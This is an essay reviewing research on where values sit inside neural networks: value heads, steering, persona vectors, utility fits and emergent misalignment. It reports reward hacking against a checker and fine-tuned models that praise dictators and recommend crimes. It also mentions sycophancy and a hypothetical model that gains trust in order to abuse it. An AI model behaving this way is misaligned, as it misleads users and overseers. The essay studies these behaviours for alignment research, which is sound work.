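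Specialized models still contributed to that experiment by turning GPT-6.2's shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and choosing which candidates to test. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent, though in a separate experiment. In a second test, GPT-6 redesigned the sequences itself, writing 182 new versions of the loops that nanobodies (small antibodies) use to attach to their targets, and 128 of them worked. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a required feature. A newer internal OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs on that benchmark, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion.

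Anthropic's Claude had taken a different route a few months earlier. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that it produced working designs for 14 of 15 targets by operating a collection of specialized models, with the help of a very long prompt about how to run such a project. This arrangement looks rather like Fodor's picture of the mind, with Claude in the role of the central systems. The specialized models are also separable, because an engineer can replace one without retraining Claude. They are still improving, and in October 2026 UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* announced a new one that outperforms its predecessors.

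OpenAI's result shows that a general-purpose model can learn a specialist's job. It is weaker evidence that skills carry over between domains, because GPT-6's training text almost certainly included a lot of biology, and nobody has reported how well it would design proteins without that text. A general-purpose model may also contain specialized parts, so we can't infer how it is organized inside from its range of abilities.

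### Why shared skills do not imply shared values

Even if all of a model's skills relied on the same machinery, its values might not. Suppose the rooms in Agent A's row now have doors, and the agent learns to open them while looking for cheese. If an engineer then swaps the two numbers in its table, the agent will look for water instead, and it can still open the doors on the way. The skill carries over completely, but learning it did not change which item the agent sought.

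An AI's values could be general even if its skills are separate. For example, it might have unrelated abilities in chess, contract law and protein design, but a single tendency to please its user that affects how it uses all three.

Training a model in a skill can unintentionally change its values. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards any answer the checking program accepts, so the model may learn mathematics, but it may also learn to satisfy the checker by any available means. That tendency could spread to domains where mathematical skill doesn't help, so researchers have to measure the transfer of behavior separately from the transfer of skill.

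Ordinary test scores often mix honesty with accuracy. If a model makes fewer false statements about medicine after training in mathematics, it may have become more honest or just more accurate. To tell which, researchers would need questions that the model can already answer correctly but has some reason to answer differently.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closer to measuring a value while a model learns something else. The researchers took a model that had learned compassion for animals during an intermediate stage of training and trained copies of it on either helpfulness or coding. Helpfulness training eroded the compassion more than coding training did, with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On a broader, multilingual test of moral reasoning, the two copies trained with reinforcement learning scored about the same, 28.0 percent after helpfulness training and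 25.9 percent after coding.

The first result makes sense if being helpful sometimes competes with concern for animals and writing code does not. The second is harder to interpret. Both copies scored much lower than the copies given supervised fine-tuning, even though they trained on fewer examples (1,500 rather than 5,000). Learning to code may have weakened the model's moral concerns, or the training may have made it worse at answering questions in general.

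## Where have researchers found values inside trained networks?

Because scores on moral tests are hard to interpret, some researchers look for values inside the network. They have found groups of units, attention heads and directions that affect which goals a model pursues and which values it expresses. Most of these pass the first two tests for a localized value, because a probe can read information from them and steering them shifts behavior. Evidence from ablation is less common, and hardly anyone has checked whether a change lasts through later training.

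### A goal in a maze

The maze-solving network that Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied in 2023 is an early example. It was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, as if it had learned two goals.

The team recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from its activity, the network mostly behaved as though there were no cheese. They could also draw it towards a chosen square by raising the activity for that square in one of the groups of units that tracked the cheese. This worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right corner, so they could only partly redirect the network.

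The researchers knew where the cheese was in the maze, so they could easily recognize units that tracked it. Honesty has no physical position to check against. Anyone looking for it in a language model must first collect examples of it, and what they find depends on what those examples have in common.

### Value heads

Ma and colleagues looked for values in the attention heads of six language models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Their examples of honesty came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. For harmlessness, they used conversations in which people had compared two responses. They treated the preferred response as harmless and the other as harmful. They ran each question and answer through a model, recorded every head's output at the last word, and trained a probe on each head to distinguish good answers from bad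 ones.

In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 percent of the 1,152 attention heads scored above 0.8 for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness or coherence, which means at most 34 heads for each trait. More heads could detect whether an answer was long or complex, which is unsurprising because length and complexity are more superficial features of a text.

The team then almost completely suppressed the 15 percent of heads with the best probe scores for each trait, or about 154 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they suppressed an equal number of randomly chosen heads. The scores below are the share of answers that another AI model judged to have the trait.

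| Trait in Llama-3.1-8B | No heads masked | Random heads masked | Value heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness (one of two tests) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Masking the honesty heads lowered the honesty score by 0.47, but masking random heads lowered it by 0.20, so only about 0.27 of the fall is specific to the honesty heads. That is still a large effect, since masking the honesty heads left a score of 0.14, about three standard deviations below the average for five random selections (mean 0.40, standard deviation 0.08). Honesty, helpfulness and coherence passed this test in all six models.

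The results for harmlessness were less consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, masking the harmlessness heads lowered one harmlessness score from 0.59 to 0.34, but masking a random selection of heads lowered it further, to 0.24. That selection may have been unrepresentative, because five random selections averaged 0.44, though the difference between 0.44 and 0.34 was not statistically significant. In Yi-1.5-9B, the score was 0.37 with the harmlessness heads masked and averaged 0.35 with random heads masked, so masking the harmlessness heads did no more damage.

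The attention heads for different values also overlap heavily. In Llama-3.1-8B, honesty and harmlessness each have roughly 154 heads and share 95 of them, while two random sets of that size would share about 23. Masking the heads for any one of honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness also lowered the scores for the other two. Neither honesty nor harmlessness has its own module in this model, even if a module is just a part specialized for one function.

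Steering can be more selective than masking, because a single head can carry several directions. In the shared heads, the directions for honesty and harmlessness were almost perpendicular, at 94 degrees on average, so a push along one would barely move the activity along the other. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness were 64 degrees apart, so pushing one unit along the first would also move the activity about 0.44 units along the second. In practice, steering had small effects, raising the honesty score from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B.

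Ma and colleagues also report that masking value heads did not affect how well the models predicted ordinary text. But their measure of prediction error for Llama-3.1-8B was 10.14 whether they masked value heads, random heads or none. Masking random heads had cut the honesty score by a third, so one would expect at least a slight change in prediction error too. Either the measure was insensitive to the damage or the masking did not take effect in that test, so the result is weak evidence that the rest of the model's behavior was unaffected.

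The honesty heads may also represent something other than honesty. When asked what happens if someone cuts an earthworm in half, Yi-1.5-9B answered that both halves would probably survive. With its honesty heads steered, it answered that the far half would eventually die. The second answer is more accurate, but the first may have been an honest mistake. TruthfulQA measures whether answers are true, so these heads may help the model recall facts or recognize misconceptions, rather than make it say what it believes.

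### Values with and without a prompt

Other researchers look for directions that correspond to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values, which include achievement, power, security, tradition and benevolence. In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

A model may express a value because its training made it likely to, or because it was prompted to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, call these "intrinsic" and "prompted" values and ask whether they depend on the same mechanisms. They collected responses to 26,334 questions asked by real users, with and without an instruction to prioritize a particular value. For each condition, they averaged the model's activity over the responses that expressed the value and subtracted the average over those that did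 not. This gave them an intrinsic direction and a prompted direction for each value.

The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct along each direction and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which uses a six-point scale. On average, the intrinsic directions raised the score for the intended value by 1.74 points and the prompted ones by 2.21. The directions were found using English text but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they represent more than particular English words.

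To isolate what was specific to each direction, the researchers removed the part it shared with the other. For example, if the intrinsic direction were (4, 3) and the prompted one (5, 0), removing the shared part from the first would leave (0, 3). After this, the intrinsic directions raised scores by only 0.47 points, while the prompted ones still raised them by 1.62. Most of the intrinsic effect therefore came from something the two directions share, while prompting added something the intrinsic directions lacked.

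Prompting added something similar for all ten values, which seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions. Steering models along it also made them better at following an instruction about grammatical gender in a translation task. A developer who looked for benevolence by prompting a model to be benevolent could therefore find a direction that is partly about obedience.

The shared parts of the ten directions formed a pattern similar to Schwartz's circle. This shows that the model represents how human values relate to one another, but it could have learned that from text without holding those values itself. The researchers' test with text adventure games is better evidence about behavior. Steering towards power made a model seek power more often in the games, and steering towards benevolence made it seek power less often.

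### Changing one value without changing others

Steering a model towards one value often strengthens others. In *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "value leakage" and propose a way to measure it. Suppose steering a model towards achievement makes it choose power 20 percentage points more often, and steering it directly towards power makes it choose power 40 points more often. The leakage from achievement to power is then 20/40, or 0.5.

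The team tried to reduce leakage by editing individual neurons instead of adding a direction to a layer's whole activity. They first trained a probe for each value, then selected the neurons, usually about 3 percent, whose outputs pointed most strongly along or against the probe's direction. As the model answered, they strengthened contributions that pushed toward the value and weakened those that pushed against it. At a typical setting, a neuron that pushed toward achievement with an activity of 2 would go up to 3.8, while one that pushed against it with the same activity would go down to 0.2.

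Llama-3-8B chose the option that reflected achievement in 6 percent of test scenarios before editing and 52 percent after. Editing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell slightly, from 65.7 to 64.1 percent. Average leakage was 0.402, compared with 0.673 for an earlier method that steered whole layers.

This is better evidence of separability than Ma and colleagues' results, because Yang and colleagues measured the side effects on other values and on general knowledge. Even with this method, the average side effect on another value was two fifths as large as the effect of targeting that value directly. The remaining side effects were mostly between values that Schwartz's theory groups together, and Yang and colleagues doubt that editing could ever isolate these values completely. Some of these side effects may even be appropriate,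 since a person who came to care more about success would probably also care more about influence.

The tests used single questions, so they do not show whether the edited values would persist through a long conversation. Like steering, the edit lasts only while someone applies it.

### Neurons that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, use the term "value neurons" in a different sense, for units that track expected reward. In their experiments, expected reward is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. They trained a probe to estimate this chance from a layer's activity, then removed the inputs that the probe relied on least. The probe worked about as well with less than 1 percent of its inputs.

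These units predicted somewhat better than chance whether a model's answer would be right, before the model began writing it. They scored 0.67 on average, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based only on the question's length scored 0.62. The team also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in expected reward. For example, if a step in a proof raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.8, the signal is 0.5.

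Xu and colleagues set the top 1 percent of these value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. This lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2 percent to an average of 20.3 percent across the four layers tested. Zeroing random units barely affected accuracy. Zeroing the value neurons did little harm to recall of facts, which the team tested in only one layer. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with units whose activity is unusually large. Zeroing those units could damage reasoning even if they have nothing to do with reward.

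Even if the finding holds up, these neurons carry estimates of how likely the model is to succeed, not values in the sense of what it tends to pursue or avoid. A student can know that she will probably fail an exam without caring whether she passes. Likewise, suppose one model solves mathematics problems to help people and another solves them to gain trust that it will later abuse. If both are equally good at mathematics, their estimates of success could be identical, so reading those estimates would not reveal what either model is trying to achieve.

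The neurons that Xu and colleagues identified also differ from the neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex that track the value of juice. The monkey's neurons respond according to how much it likes each juice, whereas the probe that identified the network's neurons was trained on an answer key that people had written.

### Directions for character

Values may also be part of a broader character, or persona, that a model adopts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions for traits such as evil or sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can find such a direction from only a description of the trait. It compares the model's average activity in responses that show the trait with that in responses that don't. Developers can subtract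 the direction to suppress the trait, or track it to see whether the model's character is changing. A single direction can also control whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters on a larger scale. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion weights play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and averaged each model's activity in each role. A few directions captured most of the differences between roles. The most important one ran from fantastical characters to those resembling the helpful assistant that chatbots normally play.

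Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to lose its usual identity. When the researchers asked Qwen 3 32B where it came from while it was playing an economist, it normally said that a company had developed it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. A model that had only been pretrained already had a similar set of directions, so the assistant may be based partly on helpful people in the training text. Related persona directions help explain why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misconduct.

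A model's position along the axis can change during a conversation. It stayed near the assistant end when people asked about code, but moved away when they described emotional distress or pressed the model about its own nature. The latest message predicted 53 to 77 percent of the variation in position. The axis therefore describes activity that reflects the character a model is playing at the moment, while how readily the model takes on other characters depends on its weights.

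Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models in character. They set a minimum amount of the assistant direction and, whenever a model's activity contained less, added enough to reach the minimum. For example, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the activity is (4, 2) and the minimum is 6. The activity contains 4 units of the direction, so the method adds 2 more, which gives (5.2, 3.6). If the activity already contained 7 units, the method would not change it. In two models, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign the model a harmful persona. Scores for mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence did not fall.

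This intervention passes the test of leaving the model's other abilities intact, but the axis doesn't measure how good the model's values are. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon role led to more harmful responses. An observer could use the axis to tell that a model had stopped playing the assistant, but would need other evidence to know what it now valued.

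### Do models have a consistent scale of preferences?

A more ambitious claim is that language models have preferences that fit on a single scale, like the common currency that neuroeconomists look for in the brain. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

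The researchers then looked for a *utility function*, a set of numbers that would account for these choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x has an average utility of 2, y has 1, and both have a variance of 0.5, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

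Larger models fit this pattern better. They also made fewer of the circular choices seen in people with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Probes could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and did so more accurately in larger models.

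The fitted utilities showed preferences that developers would not want. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States, although it might deny valuing lives differently by country if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in AI and that developers should learn to control them.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) questions whether a model has coherent values just because a utility function fits its choices among a fixed list of statements. The study varied statements by degree to form ladders. A model that likes the prospect of poverty falling by 10 percent, for example, should like a fall of 20 percent even more. The study built 100 ladders and compared every step with 30 other statements, asking about each pair 20 times. If a model's values are coherent, a statement should win more often with each step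 up the ladder, but the results cast doubt on whether models have such values. A utility function can therefore fit the choices it was built from and still fail to predict how a model will respond to slightly different versions of the same outcomes.

An even more serious objection is that a model's stated values may not govern its actions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60 percent of the time. That suggests some connection, but these answers are still statements rather than actions.

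*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of new choices between pairs of outcomes in seven recent models, but that these preferences did not work as incentives. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) likewise cites an attempt to make models work harder by appealing to their preferences, which had no reliable effect. If a person said she would much rather have one charity receive money than another, but worked no harder when her preferred charity stood to benefit, we would have reason to doubt how much she cared.

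Preferences inferred from decisions may be more informative. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes and inferred their trade-offs from those choices. These *revealed preferences* described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. They may be less orderly, however, since another study, cited in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found them only moderately coherent.

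Mazeika and colleagues found a real pattern in the models' answers, but it may just be a consistent way of answering a certain kind of question, with only limited influence on what the models do. This is also why audits for hidden objectives cannot rely on asking a model what its objectives are.

### A direction for what a model prefers

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used decisions instead of statements. They offered a model pairs of tasks, such as a mathematics problem and a piece of fiction, and let it choose which to complete. From these choices they worked out a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activity. They call the probe's direction a "preference vector".

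Such a probe could succeed just by recognizing topics that the model usually prefers, such as mathematics. The researchers therefore trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth. In Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's utilities fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. The probe also outperformed a similar one that used a separate model's summary of each task.

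The best test kept the tasks the same and changed what the model preferred. The team took 500 harmful tasks from an existing collection and used a language model to rewrite each one as a harmless task on the same topic. Normally, the probe rated the harmless versions higher, by 4.52 points on average. When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, the probe rated the harmful versions higher, by 1.15 points. The comparison probe, which used only the text, still rated the harmless versions higher. Telling the model "you adore cheese" also raised the probe's ratings of tasks about cheese, in line with the change in the model's choices.

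A probe that only detected harmful topics would not have reversed its ratings, so this is some of the best evidence that a probe can track a preference and not just a topic. Steering supports the same conclusion. The researchers added the direction to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. The chance that Gemma would choose a given task ranged from about 1 percent when they steered against it to about 99 percent when they steered toward it. Steering equally strongly in a random direction had no effect.

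However, the direction represents something like "this is a task to choose", and which tasks count depends on the character the model is playing, so the direction does not show which values a model has. Steering along it changed the choices of every character the team tested, and appeared to make the evil character more evil. Strengthening this direction would not be enough to make a model kinder, just as making Agent A's planner pursue more strongly whichever item has the larger number would not redirect the agent to the water.

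Besides the preference vector, Gilg and colleagues found several perpendicular directions that also track preferences, so removing one might leave the others intact, as with the copies that Jiang found in networks that track brackets. Steering did not work the same way in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe could predict that model's choices.

Most of the characters in these experiments came from prompts, but the team also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist. A probe trained on the normal assistant could not predict the sadist's preferences, or vice versa. Probes did carry over between several fine-tuned characters in a much smaller Llama model, but a developer who has found a reliable preference direction would still need to test it again after any further training.

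## Why can narrow training change a model's values everywhere?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It could happen because the model's values are spread through everything it knows, or because the training changed one small part that the whole network uses.

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requests ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, such as a file that anyone can alter, without mentioning the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked it questions unrelated to programming.

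How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the researchers picked the eight afterwards because those questions brought out interesting behavior, so the lower figure is a better guide to how common the effect is.

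*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparison datasets from the original study. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that users asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and whether the user wanted the flaws seems to matter.

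Other kinds of data have the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects that included health, law and car maintenance. After training on the car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got some broad misalignment even from harmless examples, by training a model to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

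### Two explanations

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations. On the *inference* account, fine-tuning changes what kind of author the model imitates. Pretraining text comes from many authors, and someone who is reckless or malicious about one subject is often like that about others too. A model that has learned this pattern can fit the insecure code by imitating such a person, which changes its answers on every subject.

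Suppose the model assigns a 1 percent chance to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would leave a security flaw in half of its programs, and a careful one in 1 percent. One flawed program raises the chance of malice to 34 percent, and a second raises it to 96 percent. But if the user asked for flawed code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the chance stays at 1 percent. Language models probably don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training them to predict the examples could have a similar effect.

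On the *accumulation* account, the broad change is a side effect. Training adjusts whichever weights help the model write insecure code, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behavior. This spillover would be unsurprising in a network that uses the same units for many features.

The comparison with educational code favors inference, because the assistant writes the same programs in both datasets. Inference also predicts that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects should increase broad misalignment, since bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad author than bad advice on one. If the effect were only spillover, spreading the data more thinly should weaken it.

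In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the link in the weight changes. They took models already misaligned by training on insecure code, calculated how each training example would push the weights, and compared this with the push from the models' harmful answers on other subjects. They then measured how often a random insecure program matched the harmful answers better than a random secure program did. The figure was 86.5 percent in a Mistral model but only 60.4 percent in a Qwen model, where chance is 50 percent. Insecure code and unrelated harmful answers can therefore push a network in similar directions, but both accounts predict that.

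### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more easily than one misaligned in a single domain. According to Reddy and colleagues' summary, the general solution fits the training data better, is more stable, and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

Agent A, the cheese-seeking agent, shows why this could happen. Suppose an engineer trains it to go to the water, using only examples that start in room 4. Swapping the two numbers in its table fits every example. The agent would need an extra rule to seek water from room 4 and cheese from everywhere else, and the examples don't reward learning one. Likewise, training a model only on bad medical advice does little to teach it to limit the bad advice to medicine.

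In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to make the effects of training narrower by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They trained copies of one model on risky financial advice and looked for a copy that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest such advantage was about 4 points out of 100. Varying the step size was evidently not enough to keep the effects narrow, though other methods might be.

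How much of the network training can change also matters. Developers often save computing power with *low-rank adaptation*, which restricts the weight changes to a small number of patterns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on insecure code, once with low-rank adaptation and once with every weight adjustable. Low-rank adaptation made 3.4 percent of the model's answers misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent for full training. They suggest that a restricted model fits the code through a general shift in character because that takes few changes, and that a less restricted model can fit the code without it. But training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment even when every weight was adjustable, so the restriction cannot be the whole explanation.

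Schreiber and Goldstein's results are harder to fit with the idea that the general lesson is easier. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became broadly misaligned both times. When broad misalignment did appear, the model had on average gained 93 percent of its skill at writing insecure code by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. The narrow skill apparently came first, and the general shift may have helped only with the errors that remained. Stopping the training early would often have avoided the broad misalignment with little loss of that skill.

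### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

To find what fine-tuning on bad data had changed in GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into about 2.1 million features. They found the features that had become more active after the fine-tuning and tested them by steering, which means adding a feature to the model's activity or subtracting it. Ten features had especially strong effects. The strongest, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model misaligned when they added it and suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models when they subtracted it. It resembles the persona vectors other researchers have found for traits such as sycophancy.

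Such features may come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Steering a normal model with a single feature made as many as 62 percent of its answers misaligned.

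These studies chose their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training had made it misaligned. The model read the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious, so any difference in its activity came from the description of the speaker.

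Nadaf did this separately for four domains, including code and sports, and extracted a *subspace* for each. A subspace is a set of directions taken together, like the floor of a room, which contains two of the room's three directions. Each subspace contained four directions out of 5,120. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), the subspaces for different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker similarly whether the subject was code or sports.

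Nadaf next tested whether this shared subspace causes misalignment. Removing it from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent of answers to 0.0 percent, while removing a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding increasing amounts of the persona subspace to the original model raised the rate from 0.0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. Adding a random direction of the same strength caused no misalignment.

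Removing the subspace later was less effective. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and removed the subspace only while the finished model answered questions, misalignment fell by about a third. The finished model may have other ways to express the persona, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

The result is seriously limited because the model trained without the subspace also failed to learn the narrow behavior. Its score for bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to 0.00. Nadaf may have removed the model's general ability to play a bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The random subspace may also have been too easy a comparison, because it could have carried much less of the network's activity. The result also comes from only one model. That model had already learned to be an assistant, so the subspace may not come from pretraining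 alone.

Nadaf thinks the results favor inference over accumulation, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that the subspace matters. An AI judge rated 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the model's answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on educational code. The contrast that first suggested the inference account was therefore absent or even reversed.

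It did appear in a more sensitive measure, which tracks how strongly the model favors prewritten bad answers over good ones. The first step of training on insecure code shifted this preference more than the first step on educational code did. But the difference was only about 7 percent of the shift that both produced, and ordinary chat examples shifted the preference in the same direction slightly more than insecure code did.

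Nadaf also spread the same amount of bad data across four domains instead of one. Training on this mix made the model more likely to produce prewritten bad answers than adding together the weight changes from four separate training runs did. The inference account predicts this extra effect, but it was about a tenth of the total. The judge rated 26.9 percent of answers as misaligned after training on four domains and an average of 15.4 percent after training on one, a difference that could be due to chance.

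### Why editing the weights afterwards failed

If a few directions carry a harmful persona, developers might hope to train a model normally and then cut the persona out of its weights. Nadaf tried three ways of doing this, and none worked:

1. The first edit tried to remove the general disposition while sparing the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. It did no less damage to the ability than to the disposition.
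2. The second subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight changes that belonged to the persona. That part made up only 0.3 percent of the changes, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.
3. The third altered the weights so that they would no longer write into the persona subspace. Adding the persona back to the model's activity caused misalignment at the same dose as before the edit, and about 97 percent of the persona pattern had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear.

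The difference between weights and activity helps explain these failures. A network computes its activity over many layers, so weight changes that look nothing like the persona directions can still produce activity along them. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona subspace during training, misalignment was still 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the restriction.

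Fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a small set of weight directions that didn't line up with the persona's activity. Nadaf never edited those directions after training, and all three edits relied on the important changes lining up with that activity. A better-aimed edit might still work. But as with facts, developers can find a persona in a network's activity without learning which weights to change.

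Intervening during training can also make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt steered models away from a persona direction throughout fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19 to 28 percent in a model with 32 billion weights, and from about 24 to 50 percent in one with 7 billion. A likely reason, which Nadaf also mentions, is that training adjusts the weights to counteract a constant push in one direction. Removing the direction altogether avoids this because there is no push to counteract.

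### The same attention heads in three models

Some part of the network has to produce the pattern of activity that a persona direction describes. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion weights: one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

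For each copy, they found the direction in the model's activity that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones. They transferred the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model and measured how far this shifted the original's activity along that direction. They ranked 368 heads by this shift, and the same three were among the top five in every copy.

To test whether these heads affect behavior, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of five heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that an AI judge rated as misaligned but coherent.

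| Fine-tuning data | No heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Top five heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 33.5% | 22.9% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 55.3% | 12.5% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 42.6% | 11.1% |

Replacing five heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models without making the answers less coherent. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where random replacements accounted for about a third of the drop. These rates are imprecise because they come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. A head's output also depends on earlier layers, so these heads may pass the misalignment along rather than cause it.

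### A localized cause with a broad effect

Broad misconduct after narrow training does not show that a model's values are spread out. If training in room 4 swaps the two numbers in Agent A's table, the agent's behavior also changes in rooms 2 and 3 because its goal is in one place. In Agent B, the same training changes only the instruction for room 4.

A broad change after narrow training is some evidence against the idea that a model stores its values case by case. It does not establish that the values are localized, because a network whose parts are thoroughly mixed together could also change everywhere at once. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as Nadaf and Haseeb and Tahir did. In their models, a few directions or attention heads had large effects on answers about many subjects, so a representation can be localized in the network and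 still have domain-general effects.

These experiments localized a pattern of activity and some of the heads that help produce it, but not all the weights responsible. A persona also combines many values. The toxic persona in GPT-4o affects honesty, respect for the law and concern for people, so locating it does not show that each of these values has its own location. Nadaf could not block the persona without also losing the narrow behavior, so the evidence for localization is better than the evidence for separability.

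### How evenly the misalignment spreads

The change is broad but very uneven. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activity to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the prompts least like that data drew the least harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the fine-tuning data and harmfulness was −0.73. Li and colleagues averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, so answers to single prompts are probably harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's activity before fine-tuning could predict 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions.

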